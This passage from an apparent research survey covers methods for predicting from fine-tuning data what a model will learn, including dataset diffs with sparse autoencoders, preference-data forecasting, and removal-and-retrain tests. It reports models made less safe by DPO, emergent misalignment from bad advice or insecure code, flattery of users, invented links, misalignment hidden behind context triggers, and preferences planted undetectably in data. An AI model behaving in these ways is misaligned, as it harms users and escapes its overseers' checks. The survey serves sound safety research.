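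Jiang and colleagues first tested the ranking on known differences. They had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot responses in 13 tones, such as casual or organized, and compared each rewritten set with the originals. They also compared descriptions of films in one genre with those of films in other genres. GPT-5 then compared the true difference with the labels of the top five features, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for films. When GPT-5 instead read both sets and described the main difference in a sentence, its descriptions scored 0.78 and 0.90. The features had an advantage, because GPT-5 was told to score the closest match among several labels.

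Some matches were indirect. For "organized" responses, a top feature was about transitions between questions and answers in educational texts.

The researchers then looked for unknown differences between models by comparing each of three models with nine others on 1,000 chat prompts. For each property, they measured the gap between the model and whichever of the other nine showed it most. The share of responses asking for more context was 46 percentage points higher for Grok-4 than for the next model. GPT-OSS-120B led by 38 points in using tables, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 51 points in opening with an eager phrase such as "Of course!"

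Across the comparisons, the hypotheses found using the features had larger average differences than those from two methods based only on language models, which also used about two to eight times as many tokens. The difference in token use was greatest when comparing many models, because each text's features need to be computed only once. A team could likewise store the tags for its old dataset and compare every new version with them. When there were only two sets of responses, which is closer to comparing two versions of a dataset, the language-model methods used about twice as many tokens and produced valid hypotheses about as often as the features did.

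Kempf and colleagues found that neither their improved language-model method nor the features were clearly better. In three comparisons, both produced hypotheses with similar frequency and accuracy. The language model described broader behaviours, while the features often pointed to particular symbols. For example, when a new version of a Gemini model began to use more tables, the language model described tables that organise information, and the features pointed to vertical bars and hyphens. The features also showed an increase in mathematical notation more explicitly. Running both makes sense if the budget allows it.

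All these feature experiments used model outputs or labelled texts. Neither team compared two training datasets and then checked the list of differences against models trained on each. The closest case is the comparison of groups within the Tulu 3 data, which helped explain when the model writes "I hope it is correct".

### Allowing for chance

Random samples from the same dataset will differ a little, and with tens of thousands of features, some will differ a lot. For a feature with shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ in samples of $n_A$ and $n_B$ texts, the usual test divides the difference by its standard error:

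$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{p\,(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here $p$ is the share in both samples combined. If the shares are 4.0% and 2.5% in samples of 10,000 each, $p$ is 3.25%, the standard error is 0.25 percentage points, and $z$ is about 6. With the same shares in samples of 1,000, $z$ is only about 1.9.

If the inspector had planned to test only this feature, $z$ would have to exceed 1.96 for significance at the 5% level. But testing every feature of an SAE with 65,536 features would give about 3,300 significant results even if the datasets didn't differ. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the required $z$ to about 4.95. The result from the larger samples passes this threshold, while the one from the smaller samples would not be significant even without the correction.

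The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings to a chosen level, $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $k$ where the p-value is at most $kq/m$, and accepts the first $k$ results. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues used a $q$ of 10% and kept 13 of 21 differences.

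Splitting the data also helps. The inspector can choose the 20 most promising features on one half and test only those on the other. The correction then covers only 20 tests, so the required $z$ falls to about 3.0. With 5,000 texts from each dataset for testing, true rates of 4.0% and 2.5% would give a $z$ of about 4.2.

These calculations assume that the texts are independent, which is often wrong for fine-tuning data. If the examples come in batches of ten from one template, and each batch either has the feature or lacks it, then 10,000 texts carry no more information about the feature than 1,000 independent ones, and the $z$ of 6 falls to 1.9. Resampling whole templates or sources, as with prevalence, accounts for this dependence.

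In very large datasets, even tiny differences are statistically significant. If each dataset had as many texts as the Olmo 3 SFT data, a feature present in 4.0% of one and 3.9% of the other would pass the Bonferroni correction. It is therefore better to use significance to remove doubtful features and then rank the rest by the size of the difference.

A fixed minimum difference can't replace a significance test. The 3-point minimum that Jiang and colleagues used would exclude a difference between 4.0% and 2.5%, however many texts they had. They also counted a hypothesis as valid if the judge found a difference of more than one point. With 1,000 independent responses per model and a property present in about 5% of them, one point is roughly one standard error of the difference. Their largest differences are much bigger than that, but the smallest ones on their list could be due to chance.

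### From different data to different models

Differences between datasets can carry over into models trained on them. Mansour and Heckel generated text with three models, each pretrained on a different web dataset. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89% of the generated texts to the right dataset, almost the same accuracy as on the original texts.

A model already has tendencies of its own before fine-tuning. The same researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on GPT-4o's responses to 30,000 prompts. A classifier could tell the two models' responses apart 97.4% of the time before the fine-tuning and 79.8% of the time after it. Qwen's responses had become more like GPT-4o's, but many differences remained, and the classifier's accuracy doesn't show which ones.

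A correct dataset diff, like a correct count, is not enough to predict what a model will learn. Even when a property is new to the model, the model may instead learn something that comes with it. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar problem with a comparison of happy moments reported by men and women. The women mentioned family more often, but perhaps only because they mentioned people more often in general. If a new dataset contains more compliments and more poems that users want comments on, a model might learn to compliment only poems.

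Fine-tuning can change a model most in a way that few people would look for in the data. Kempf and colleagues studied a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. A diff between that advice and ordinary chats would probably list money and risk first. But on ordinary prompts, harmful advice distinguished the fine-tuned model from the original only 3.4% of the time, while shorter answers did so on most prompts. The average answer shrank from 496 tokens to 68. A table of response lengths in the two datasets might have given some warning.

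Another of their models had learned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this from the 1,000 ordinary prompts, because the responses rarely revealed it. In such cases, looking at the probabilities the models give to each word can help. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses these to find changes from fine-tuning, even on text unrelated to the new behaviour. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings together with two models' probabilities, to find the kinds of text that one model predicts better. Both methods need the trained models, so they can test a prediction from a dataset diff only after training.

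## Predicting from the data what training will change

A count or a dataset diff describes the training text. To turn it into a forecast, an inspector has to state before training which behaviours will become more or less common, then compare that list with the trained model. The forecast may give only the direction of one change, rank many changes by size, or predict a figure, such as 30% of answers opening with a compliment. A method can rank changes well and still get the direction of many small ones wrong.

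### Frequency alone is a poor forecast

The simplest forecast is that a model will learn whatever is common in its training data. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted misleading regularities in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. In one dataset, correct solutions to maths problems always contained a particular word, such as "the" or "in". In another, the preferred reply to a question about a passage was always "no answer". They made nine such datasets and trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on each, using SFT, DPO and a related method. Then they measured accuracy on ordinary test questions. These are some of the averages over the three models:

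| Planted regularity | SFT, 10% | SFT, 90% | DPO, 10% | DPO, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: solutions contain a certain word | 55.1% | 56.7% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Maths: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% | 64.3% | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| Passages: answers contain a date | 39.9% | 42.3% | 31.1% | 30.2% |
| Passages: answers come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9% | 32.0% | 30.5% | 30.1% |
| Passages: the reply is "no answer" | 46.5% | 10.8% | 30.9% | 28.4% |

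With SFT, the same increase in frequency cut accuracy by more than three quarters in one dataset and raised it in another. But accuracy reveals only habits that make answers wrong. Replying "no answer" is itself a mistake, so that habit is easy to see. A model that puts a date in every answer can still be right, so the models may have picked up the words and dates without any effect on their scores. An inspector who is worried about a particular habit therefore has to measure it directly.

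The DPO models lost much less accuracy from the "no answer" data, but they also made only one pass through the data, at a learning rate of 0.000003, while the SFT models made three passes at 0.00002. The results therefore don't show that DPO itself protects against such regularities. Shuieh and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

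### Why the starting model matters

The most ambitious attempt at forecasting so far is *Anatomy of Post-Training*, by Usha Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire. They begin with a standard result about preference training. Suppose that a reward $r(x,y)$ scores each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and that training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$, with strength $\beta$. The ideal result of training is then

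$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. If the reward is a sum of independent contributions from concepts such as correctness, length and flattery, each concept has its own factor. If the labels multiply the odds of an opening compliment by seven, a model that opens 10% of its answers with a compliment would do so in about 44% after training. The same data would raise the rate in another model from one in 10,000 answers to about seven in 10,000.

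Bhalla and colleagues ran into this when they planted traits in the data, such as working goblins into every explanation. They replaced about 5% of the preference pairs (13,000) with pairs whose chosen response had the trait. To get the model to learn it, they also had to rewrite about 5% of the SFT responses. DPO alone would have needed more aggressive settings, which damaged the model's other abilities. After both stages, the model mentioned goblins in about half its responses to unrelated benchmark questions.

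### Starting from the responses

The main experiment used Dolci, the public fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on the SFT part of Dolci and then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the model's activations. The paper is inconsistent about which layer the activations came from (24 in the main text, 20 in the appendix) and which web texts were used to train the SAE. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers combined features that tend to be active in the same texts into 814 groups.

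They then described 259,842 preference pairs in two ways. One begins with the responses and looks for parts of the dataset where the labels favour a certain property. For pair $i$ and feature $g$, let $c_{i,g}$ be the share of tokens in the chosen response on which the feature is active, and $r_{i,g}$ the same share for the rejected response. For each group of features $T_m$, the researchers add the two:

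$$s_{i,m} = \sum_{g \in T_m} \left(c_{i,g} + r_{i,g}\right)$$

The 814 sums form a profile of what the two responses are about. The method sets aside the 5% of pairs with the least activity, then uses a version of k-means to group the rest into 512 clusters of pairs with similar profiles. Half the clusters contain 401 pairs or fewer.

The profile is designed to stay the same when the chosen and rejected responses are swapped. Suppose two pairs both involve graphic violence, and the refusal is the chosen response in one and the rejected response in the other. Their profiles are similar, so they can land in the same cluster, and it makes sense to ask which kind of response was chosen more often there. If the clusters depended on the difference between chosen and rejected responses, the two pairs would land in separate clusters. One cluster would consist of pairs with chosen refusals, so finding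 that refusals were chosen more often there would only repeat how the cluster was made.

Only after fixing the clusters do the researchers look at the labels. Their measure of preference is

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|T_m|} \sum_{g \in T_m} \Big(\mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g} > 0.01\} - \mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g} > 0.01\}\Big)$$

A feature counts as present if it is active on more than 1% of a response's tokens. It adds one to its group's total if it is present only in the chosen response, subtracts one if it is present only in the rejected response, and adds nothing if it is present in both. If a group has ten features for compliments, and four are present in the chosen response and one in the rejected response, then $u$ is $(4 - 1)/10 = 0.3$.

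The difference score compares the average inside a cluster $B_k$ with the average outside it:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in B_k} u_{i,m} \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin B_k} u_{i,m}$$

For example, if the average for compliments is 0.12 among requests for feedback on poems and 0.02 elsewhere, the score is 0.10. Subtracting the outside average removes the general effect of longer chosen responses, but also any real preference that holds everywhere. If the labels rewarded compliments equally in every cluster, the score for compliments would be zero in each one, so an inspector should also list the averages for the whole dataset.

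The 512 clusters and 814 groups of features give about 417,000 scores, and some will be large by chance. The researchers therefore keep only scores that have the same sign in the even-numbered and odd-numbered rows of the dataset, and rank them by the smaller of the two effects. Near-copies made from one template can end up in both halves, which makes this check easier to pass.

### Starting from the prompts

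The other pipeline looks for kinds of prompts where the labels favour something unusual. It groups prompt features that are active on similar prompts, and separately groups response features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together. For each group of prompt features, it selects the prompts that activate the group most strongly. It then calculates how much more the labels favour each group of response features on those prompts than on the others. The selection uses only the prompts, so it too doesn't depend on which response was chosen.

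The result is a list of conditional statements, such as "when the prompt asks for dangerous instructions, the labels favour refusals". Counting refusals across the whole dataset could show that they are more common in chosen responses, but not whether they respond to requests for weapons or to harmless questions about medicine.

### How well the predictions matched

Bhalla and colleagues sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the model before and after DPO. They ran the SAE on these responses and compared the changes in its features with the changes they had predicted from the data. $R^2$ was 0.9 for the pipeline that starts from responses and 0.58 for the one that starts from prompts. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the observed changes that the predictions account for, so these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.76.

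The researchers say the figure is lower because the clusters found from prompts are often rare. Many cover about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. Predictions for such small clusters are also likely to be less precise, which would lower the correlation even if the model learned from them.

The most worrying prediction was that training would make the model less safe, because in some clusters the chosen responses complied with harmful requests and the rejected ones refused. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the project, gives the example of a role-play in a world without ethics, in which the user wants help finding a drug dealer. After DPO, the model did become less safe on public benchmarks of harmful requests. For instance, it complied with a request about illegally modifying a pistol, supposedly for a thriller,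 that it had refused before DPO. The same decline appeared in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. DPO also reduced refusals of harmless requests, so the models had become more compliant in general.

It is less clear how surprising this was. Ai2, which develops Olmo, described the work in September 2026 as tracing an already observed decline in safety back to the data. Xiao and Aranguri had also found pairs in OLMo 2's preference data that reward compliance. The pipeline correctly linked the data to the decline, but a safety team would have tested for such a decline anyway.

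Other findings were harder to anticipate. The Goodfire team expected DPO to make the model more flattering in general, but standard tests showed little change. The prompt clusters showed a narrower problem. The chosen responses praised users for nonsensical theories of physics, and the model did this more after DPO. It also gave more links in answers about sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented. Another cluster contained requests for stories about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and the model became more willing to write them.

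### What a high R² leaves open

Individual predictions can be wrong even when $R^2$ is 0.9 across hundreds of changes, because the remaining errors have a standard deviation $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32, times that of the observed changes. If the errors are roughly normal, a behaviour with a predicted increase of 0.3 standard deviations will actually become less common about one time in six, or about one time in three when $R^2$ is 0.58. Predictions of large changes are more reliable. But a few very large changes, for example in formatting, can produce a high $R^2$ even when the other predictions are poor.

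$R^2$ also doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are right, because it would be just as high if every change were ten times larger than predicted. An inspector could know that invented links will increase more than tables but not know whether invented links will appear in 5% or 50% of answers.

The same SAE produced the predictions and measured the outcome, so an error in the SAE can affect both. Suppose a feature labelled "refusal" actually responds to apologies. If the chosen responses apologise more and the trained model does too, a prediction of more refusals will look correct even if the model doesn't refuse more often. The safety benchmarks, the count of links and the ratings by a language-model judge are better evidence because they don't depend on the SAE. But Bhalla and colleagues chose these cases from "the most interesting and egregious results". Measuring how often the method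 is right would require testing every prediction on a fixed list, such as its top 50.

The prompts for the main comparison also came from Dolci. DPO trains the model to prefer the chosen responses on these prompts, so if training works, the model's responses should move somewhat towards the properties of the chosen ones. Predicting behaviour on different prompts is harder, and the main evidence for that is again the decline on the safety benchmarks.

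SAE features show which concepts the model represents in the text, and the labels show which of these the data favours, but neither shows how training will change the model's parameters. Goodfire therefore goes too far in arguing that its approach has an important advantage because SAE features directly measure what the trained model will learn, while a language model reading the data has to guess. Having an SAE trained on the same model that was about to undergo DPO may well have helped, but few inspectors have one, and the 0.9 may not hold with a public SAE for some other model.

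### Projecting a dataset onto a trait

If an inspector already has a trait in mind, a simpler method is to check whether the data points towards it in the target model's activations. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed this in *Persona Vectors* in 2025. The direction for a trait, $v$, is the average activation on responses that show the trait minus the average on responses that don't. Averaging the Projection Difference over all $N$ examples gives a score for the dataset:

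$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v^{\top}\left[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\right]$$

As before, $y_i'$ is the model's own response to the prompt $x_i$.

*DataShield* uses a similar direction for compliance, calculated from harmful answers and refusals to the same prompts. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama 3 8B still represented harmful and harmless prompts differently, but its activations on harmful prompts had shifted towards compliance. Training on the highest-scoring examples weakened the model's safety, while training on the lowest-scoring ones largely preserved it. High-scoring examples were more often open-ended questions with long answers.

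A positive score does not by itself predict that the trait will increase. *Where do LLM values come from* (2026) points out that the direction may contain a general component that almost any dataset would share. Chen, Arditi and colleagues dealt with this by comparing several datasets along the same direction. Predicting the effect of a new dataset this way requires first training the model on other datasets and observing the results.

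The researchers behind the 2026 project instead compared 265 directions for a single dataset. Each stood for a value that a model's answers might express, such as luxury or intellectual property rights. They predicted the change in value $j$ with

$$p_j = v_j^{\top}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i\right)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the training response's activations minus those of the model's own response for SFT, or chosen minus rejected for DPO. They then trained the models and checked whether the values with the highest predictions had increased most.

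The rank correlations were positive for most models. Activations worked better for DPO, while ordinary text embeddings worked better for SFT, and 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions. Embeddings failed on a dataset of buggy code that also weakened some of the model's safety-related values. Embedding models represent this dataset much like ordinary programming, but activations from the target model gave a moderate correlation on it.

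However, many of the 265 values were related to refusing requests, and these tended to change together, so a method that correctly predicts only "fewer refusals" can get much of the ranking right. The correlation across Goodfire's groups of features may have a similar weakness, since a single change of style can affect many groups at once.

The method failed on a dataset of human preferences about harmlessness. The chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so it predicted that Olmo would become safer, but Olmo became less safe because even the chosen responses were much less safe than what it would have written itself. Goodfire's $u$ also compares only chosen and rejected responses, so it would lead to the same wrong prediction. A sensible precaution is to have the model answer a sample of the prompts before training and include its responses in the comparison.

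Training Olmo on 16,000 of its own preference pairs made it somewhat less safe. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the changes were larger and easier to predict. The swapped labels reinforced the refusals Olmo had already learned during SFT, while the original labels worked against them.

### Simulating training without doing it

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to imitate the effect of a dataset by adding its average activations to the model while it answers test questions. For each layer $l$, they calculate

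$$h^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}, \qquad \tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, h^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the model's activation at the last token of training example $i$, $a^{(l)}$ is its activation on the test question, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the data influences the answer. If the altered model names pandas as its favourite animal more often, the method predicts that training will have the same effect.

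They tested this on data that instils a preference without mentioning it. The examples came from models with instructions to love pandas, for instance, and included plain lists of numbers. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could detect the preference. These are the shares of answers from Qwen3-14B that named each favourite:

| Planted favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
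| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but was much too low, since the trained model named him almost every time. The forecast for New York had the wrong direction, as its share fell. Training on ordinary data without a planted preference also reduced New York's share, to 0.8%, so the fall seems to be a general effect of this kind of fine-tuning. Adding the data's average activations didn't reproduce the fall.

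The close forecasts are less impressive than they look because they depend on the choice of $\alpha$. According to the main text, the researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and chose the best result. If "best" means closest to the trained model, they needed the trained model's results to make the forecast. The appendix describes a fairer rule, which is to use the highest value at which the model still writes coherently. The researchers also replaced a forecast with zero if it differed from the original model by less than a threshold, which varied between models and tasks. The zeros they report for ordinary data therefore partly reflect the threshold.

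A safety test gives further reason for caution. Before training, attacks on the model succeeded 40.75% of the time. Adding the average activations of 100 harmless examples that mention safety, with $\alpha = 2$, raised the rate to 47.25%, and subtracting them raised it to 48%. Training on these examples raised it only to 41.85%. If the activations contained specific information about what the model would learn, adding and subtracting them should have had opposite effects. More likely, any disturbance of this size made the model less safe. The direction did matter with 100 examples that don't mention safety. Adding their activations gave 52.1% and subtracting them gave 40.35%, while training on the examples gave 44.85%.

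The method took about seven and a half minutes for Qwen3-14B, compared with 28 to 42 minutes for training on the data and measuring the result directly. For datasets this small, the time saved hardly justifies relying on an uncertain prediction. The method also requires someone to know what to ask, as does projection onto a trait. Someone reading a list of numbers would have no reason to ask about pandas. Goodfire's pipelines, by contrast, generate behaviours to test.

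### Side effects on other traits

A forecast that is correct about the trait in the data may still miss changes in other traits. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used SFT to teach three models one trait at a time, with 50 demonstrations each, and measured how 23 other traits changed. Across all their ways of eliciting traits, the average side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended effect. Some side effects were unwelcome, as when demonstrations of cooperation made the models more punitive and 0.84 standard deviations more willing to comply with harmful requests.

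The researchers then compared several ways of forecasting the side effects of SFT:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the result |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| Asking the model to show the trait, in a system prompt | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given definitions of the traits | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts about itself | 0.23 |

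The figures cover slightly different sets of models and runs, but the gaps between the best forecasting methods are large. Even a very capable language model could predict side effects only weakly from a description of the trait. Training other models gave the best forecast. If an inspector has the resources, a trial run on another model is therefore more useful than a longer description of the data.

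Using a system prompt takes less compute because it requires no training. The inspector asks the model to behave as the training responses do and then runs the usual tests. Putting eight examples in the prompt was less reliable. The effects of doing so had a correlation with the effects of SFT of 0.67 for the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.16 for the version fine-tuned as an assistant.

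Hunter and colleagues also found that each model changed in characteristic ways whichever trait it learned, much as New York became less popular after training on unrelated data. For example, Qwen3.5-9B moved back towards its pretrained version. A trial run on the same amount of ordinary data would help separate these general changes from the effects of the dataset under inspection. But each of these datasets taught a single trait, while a real mixture teaches many, and their side effects may add up or cancel out.

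## Inspection and attribution tested by removing data and retraining

Forecasts and influence scores can both be used to identify the training examples that should matter most. Researchers can compare the two kinds of method on the same data by removing the examples each method identifies and retraining the model. Many of these tests use emergent misalignment because the effect is large and the researchers know in advance which examples are harmful.

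### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning models on code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice and with records of models cheating on their tasks.

Fine-tuning on harmless versions of the same datasets doesn't have a comparable effect, so fine-tuning alone isn't the cause. In the original tests, the models also did not become misaligned when the training prompts explained that the flawed code was for educational purposes. A common explanation is that earlier training gave the model a representation of a malicious character. On this account, strengthening that character makes all the bad examples more likely at once, and it then affects answers on every subject.

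### Harmful examples mixed with harmless ones

Rosser and Lee ran a removal test on their mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method ranked all 12,000 examples, and they removed the top half and retrained the model. They asked the retrained model eight general questions 100 times each and had GPT-4o identify the misaligned answers.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers | Financial advice left in the data |
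|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 6,000 |
| Random half | 13.9% | 2,981 |
| Top half by EK-FAC | 12.2% | 1,751 |
| Top half by activations | 6.1% | 1,942 |
| Top half by a probe | 2.7% | 1,417 |
| Top half by a language-model judge | 0.0% | 163 |
| All financial advice | 0.0% | 0 |

The activation method measures how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on prompts that bring out the behaviour, then gives high scores to training examples whose activations shifted in the same direction.

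The judge did best although it read only the text. This test suits a judge because the harm is visible in the text and the number of removals equals the number of harmful examples. A method that can tell risky financial advice from ordinary chat will remove nearly all of the harmful examples without any information about the model. EK-FAC must estimate how each example affected the parameters, which is harder, and 1,751 of the 6,000 conversations it removed were harmless.

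With 800 answers per condition, the gap between EK-FAC and random removal is only about one standard error, so EK-FAC may not have helped. The number of harmful examples left in the data doesn't fully explain how often the models gave misaligned answers. The activation method left more financial advice in the data than EK-FAC did, but the resulting model gave half as many misaligned answers.

The judge's 0% doesn't prove that the emergent misalignment was gone either. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions, such as mixing harmful data with harmless data, can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. The data left after the judge's removals was such a mixture, with 163 pieces of financial advice among 5,837 ordinary conversations. Questions about money might still bring out misaligned behaviour that the eight general questions didn't.

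### Datasets in which every example is harmful

A judge has more difficulty ranking examples when all of them are bad, as in the career advice dataset of Paulo and colleagues. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered misalignment by about five percentage points, and removing the least influential fifth raised it by almost ten. They repeated the test with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful prompts and responses. Removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the fifth it rated least harmful raised misalignment by only about two points.

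A language model also rated how wrong, potentially harmful, subtle and confident the advice was, and how vulnerable the user was. Influential examples tended to be more wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were moderate. Choosing training examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence did.

In one of the most influential examples, the assistant advises a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post randomly on social media. In one of the least influential, it recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for advanced ones. Paulo and colleagues found no property that explained influence across the dataset, although the difference between these two examples is easy to see. Part of the explanation may be how strongly a model learns the narrow task. Training on only the least influential fifth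 also reduced the rate of bad career advice, from about 95% to slightly below 80%.

On a mixture of half bad and half good advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the 20% of examples ranked highest by EK-FAC left slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top 20%. This seems to contradict the result from the financial mixture because the two tests removed different amounts of data. Removing a fifth left a dataset in which almost two fifths of the advice was still bad, so it mattered which bad examples remained. Rosser and Lee removed half, which was enough to eliminate nearly all the bad examples, so their relative importance no longer mattered.

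How Paulo and colleagues defined the target behaviour may also have helped EK-FAC. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions from the misaligned model and had a judge score them. They then weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question. This cancels out what all the answers have in common, such as giving advice in English. Without such a contrast, influence scores can be high for training examples that merely resemble the answers in subject or style.

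A simpler score worked nearly as well as EK-FAC and was much faster to compute. It drops the Hessian and takes the cosine similarity between two gradients:

$$s(z) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta f(\theta),\; -\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)\big)$$

$f$ is a numerical measure of the behaviour and $L$ is the loss on training example $z$, as in the influence formula. The score is high if a training step on $z$ would move the parameters in a direction that strengthens the behaviour. Ranking examples by loss or length predicted almost nothing.

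### Broad habits in ordinary data

Most fine-tuning datasets don't divide neatly into a harmful half and a harmless half. For their main experiment, Rosser and Lee trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples from the SFT data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. A LoRA adapter is a small set of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Here the model was Olmo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

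They chose seven behaviours that had become more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks
- leaning towards liberal views
- leaning towards the Chinese government's views
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

A judge, a probe, activation methods and EK-FAC were each used to rank the examples for each behaviour. The top 10% or 25% were then removed and the model was retrained. At 10%, refusal was the only behaviour for which targeted removal clearly beat random removal. The probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that training run had gone badly, and the resulting model scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour too.

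Removing 25% of the data generally worked little better. When testing the habit of presenting both sides, the researchers removed more and more data in the order given by the judge. The habit became less common, but no faster than when they removed data at random.

The researchers then trained the mid-trained model on coding problems alone. Nearly all the behaviours still appeared, though bold type and validating feelings were less prominent. Only refusal did not increase at all. It returned when the researchers added the examples that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal. This supports the removal result and is good evidence that the model learned refusal from those examples.

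In the most surprising test, Rosser and Lee deleted bold markup from the data, but the share of answers that used bold did not fall. A perfect count of bold text in the training data would therefore not have helped predict how often this model used it.

One explanation is that every behaviour is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Rosser and Lee think it more likely that most of the behaviours existed before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant character that almost any chat or reasoning data brings out. The model had already been mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, including instruction data and reasoning traces. When Rosser and Lee asked the mid-trained model to continue answers that stopped just before a behaviour would have appeared, it usually showed the behaviour too. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings. Fine-tuning does seem to have taught the model to validate feelings,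 but filtering still failed to remove that behaviour.

However, the experiment was small. It trained only an adapter on 1% of the dataset, which produced a poor assistant. A separate judge found 49% of its answers at least somewhat usable, compared with 98% for the published model and 14.5% for the mid-trained one. Small changes in a habit are hard to measure when half the answers are unusable.

The researchers also repeated part of the experiment with a model that had skipped mid-training, which needed four times as much fine-tuning. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for the behavior of validating feelings. The results therefore apply most directly to models that have already seen plenty of similar data, as many current models have before SFT begins.

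The result can also depend on the test. The filter in *Alignment Forecasting* used forecasts to find harmful rows that the same classifier missed without the forecasts. Models trained on ordinary chat data with the flagged rows removed usually gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended conversations they behaved little better than models trained on all the data.

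### Attribution to a concept

An influence function normally explains a particular answer, and can favour training examples that share its vocabulary. Kowal and colleagues reduce this problem with a method called Concept Influence. They keep the influence formula but replace the probability of an answer with the strength of a concept in the model's activations:

$$f(\theta) = v^{\top} a(x_{\text{test}};\theta)$$

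Here $v$ is the direction for a trait such as "evil", and $a$ is the model's activation on a test prompt. The score estimates how training on an example changes the activation along that direction.

In one test, a model trained on extreme opinions was asked about revenge. It recommended buying a weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training examples with SAE features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence traced it to examples with features for historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

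The removal tests used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad: extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with mistakes. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four. The Vector Filter and Projection Difference, which need less compute, did well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour under test, as the extreme opinions did. The Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where wrong answers don't look evil even if training on many of them makes a model more evil.

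Concept Influence needs the fine-tuned model, its gradients and an approximation of the Hessian, so it takes as much compute as ordinary influence functions. The Vector Filter and Projection Difference need only the model as it was before fine-tuning. On the bad datasets, Kowal and colleagues compared these four methods only with each other, so the results don't show whether a judge would have done as well.

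On real data, the Vector Filter did best, though it takes the least compute. Fine-tuning a base model on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100. Training on only the 5% of the data that the Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, because the evil score generally rose with the size of the dataset.

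### Harmful preferences in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri studied a fault that nobody had planted. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B was more likely to comply with a harmful request if it came with an innocent formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. They found this by comparing the changes in the model's answers to random prompts with what the preference pairs rewarded, and clustering the similarities.

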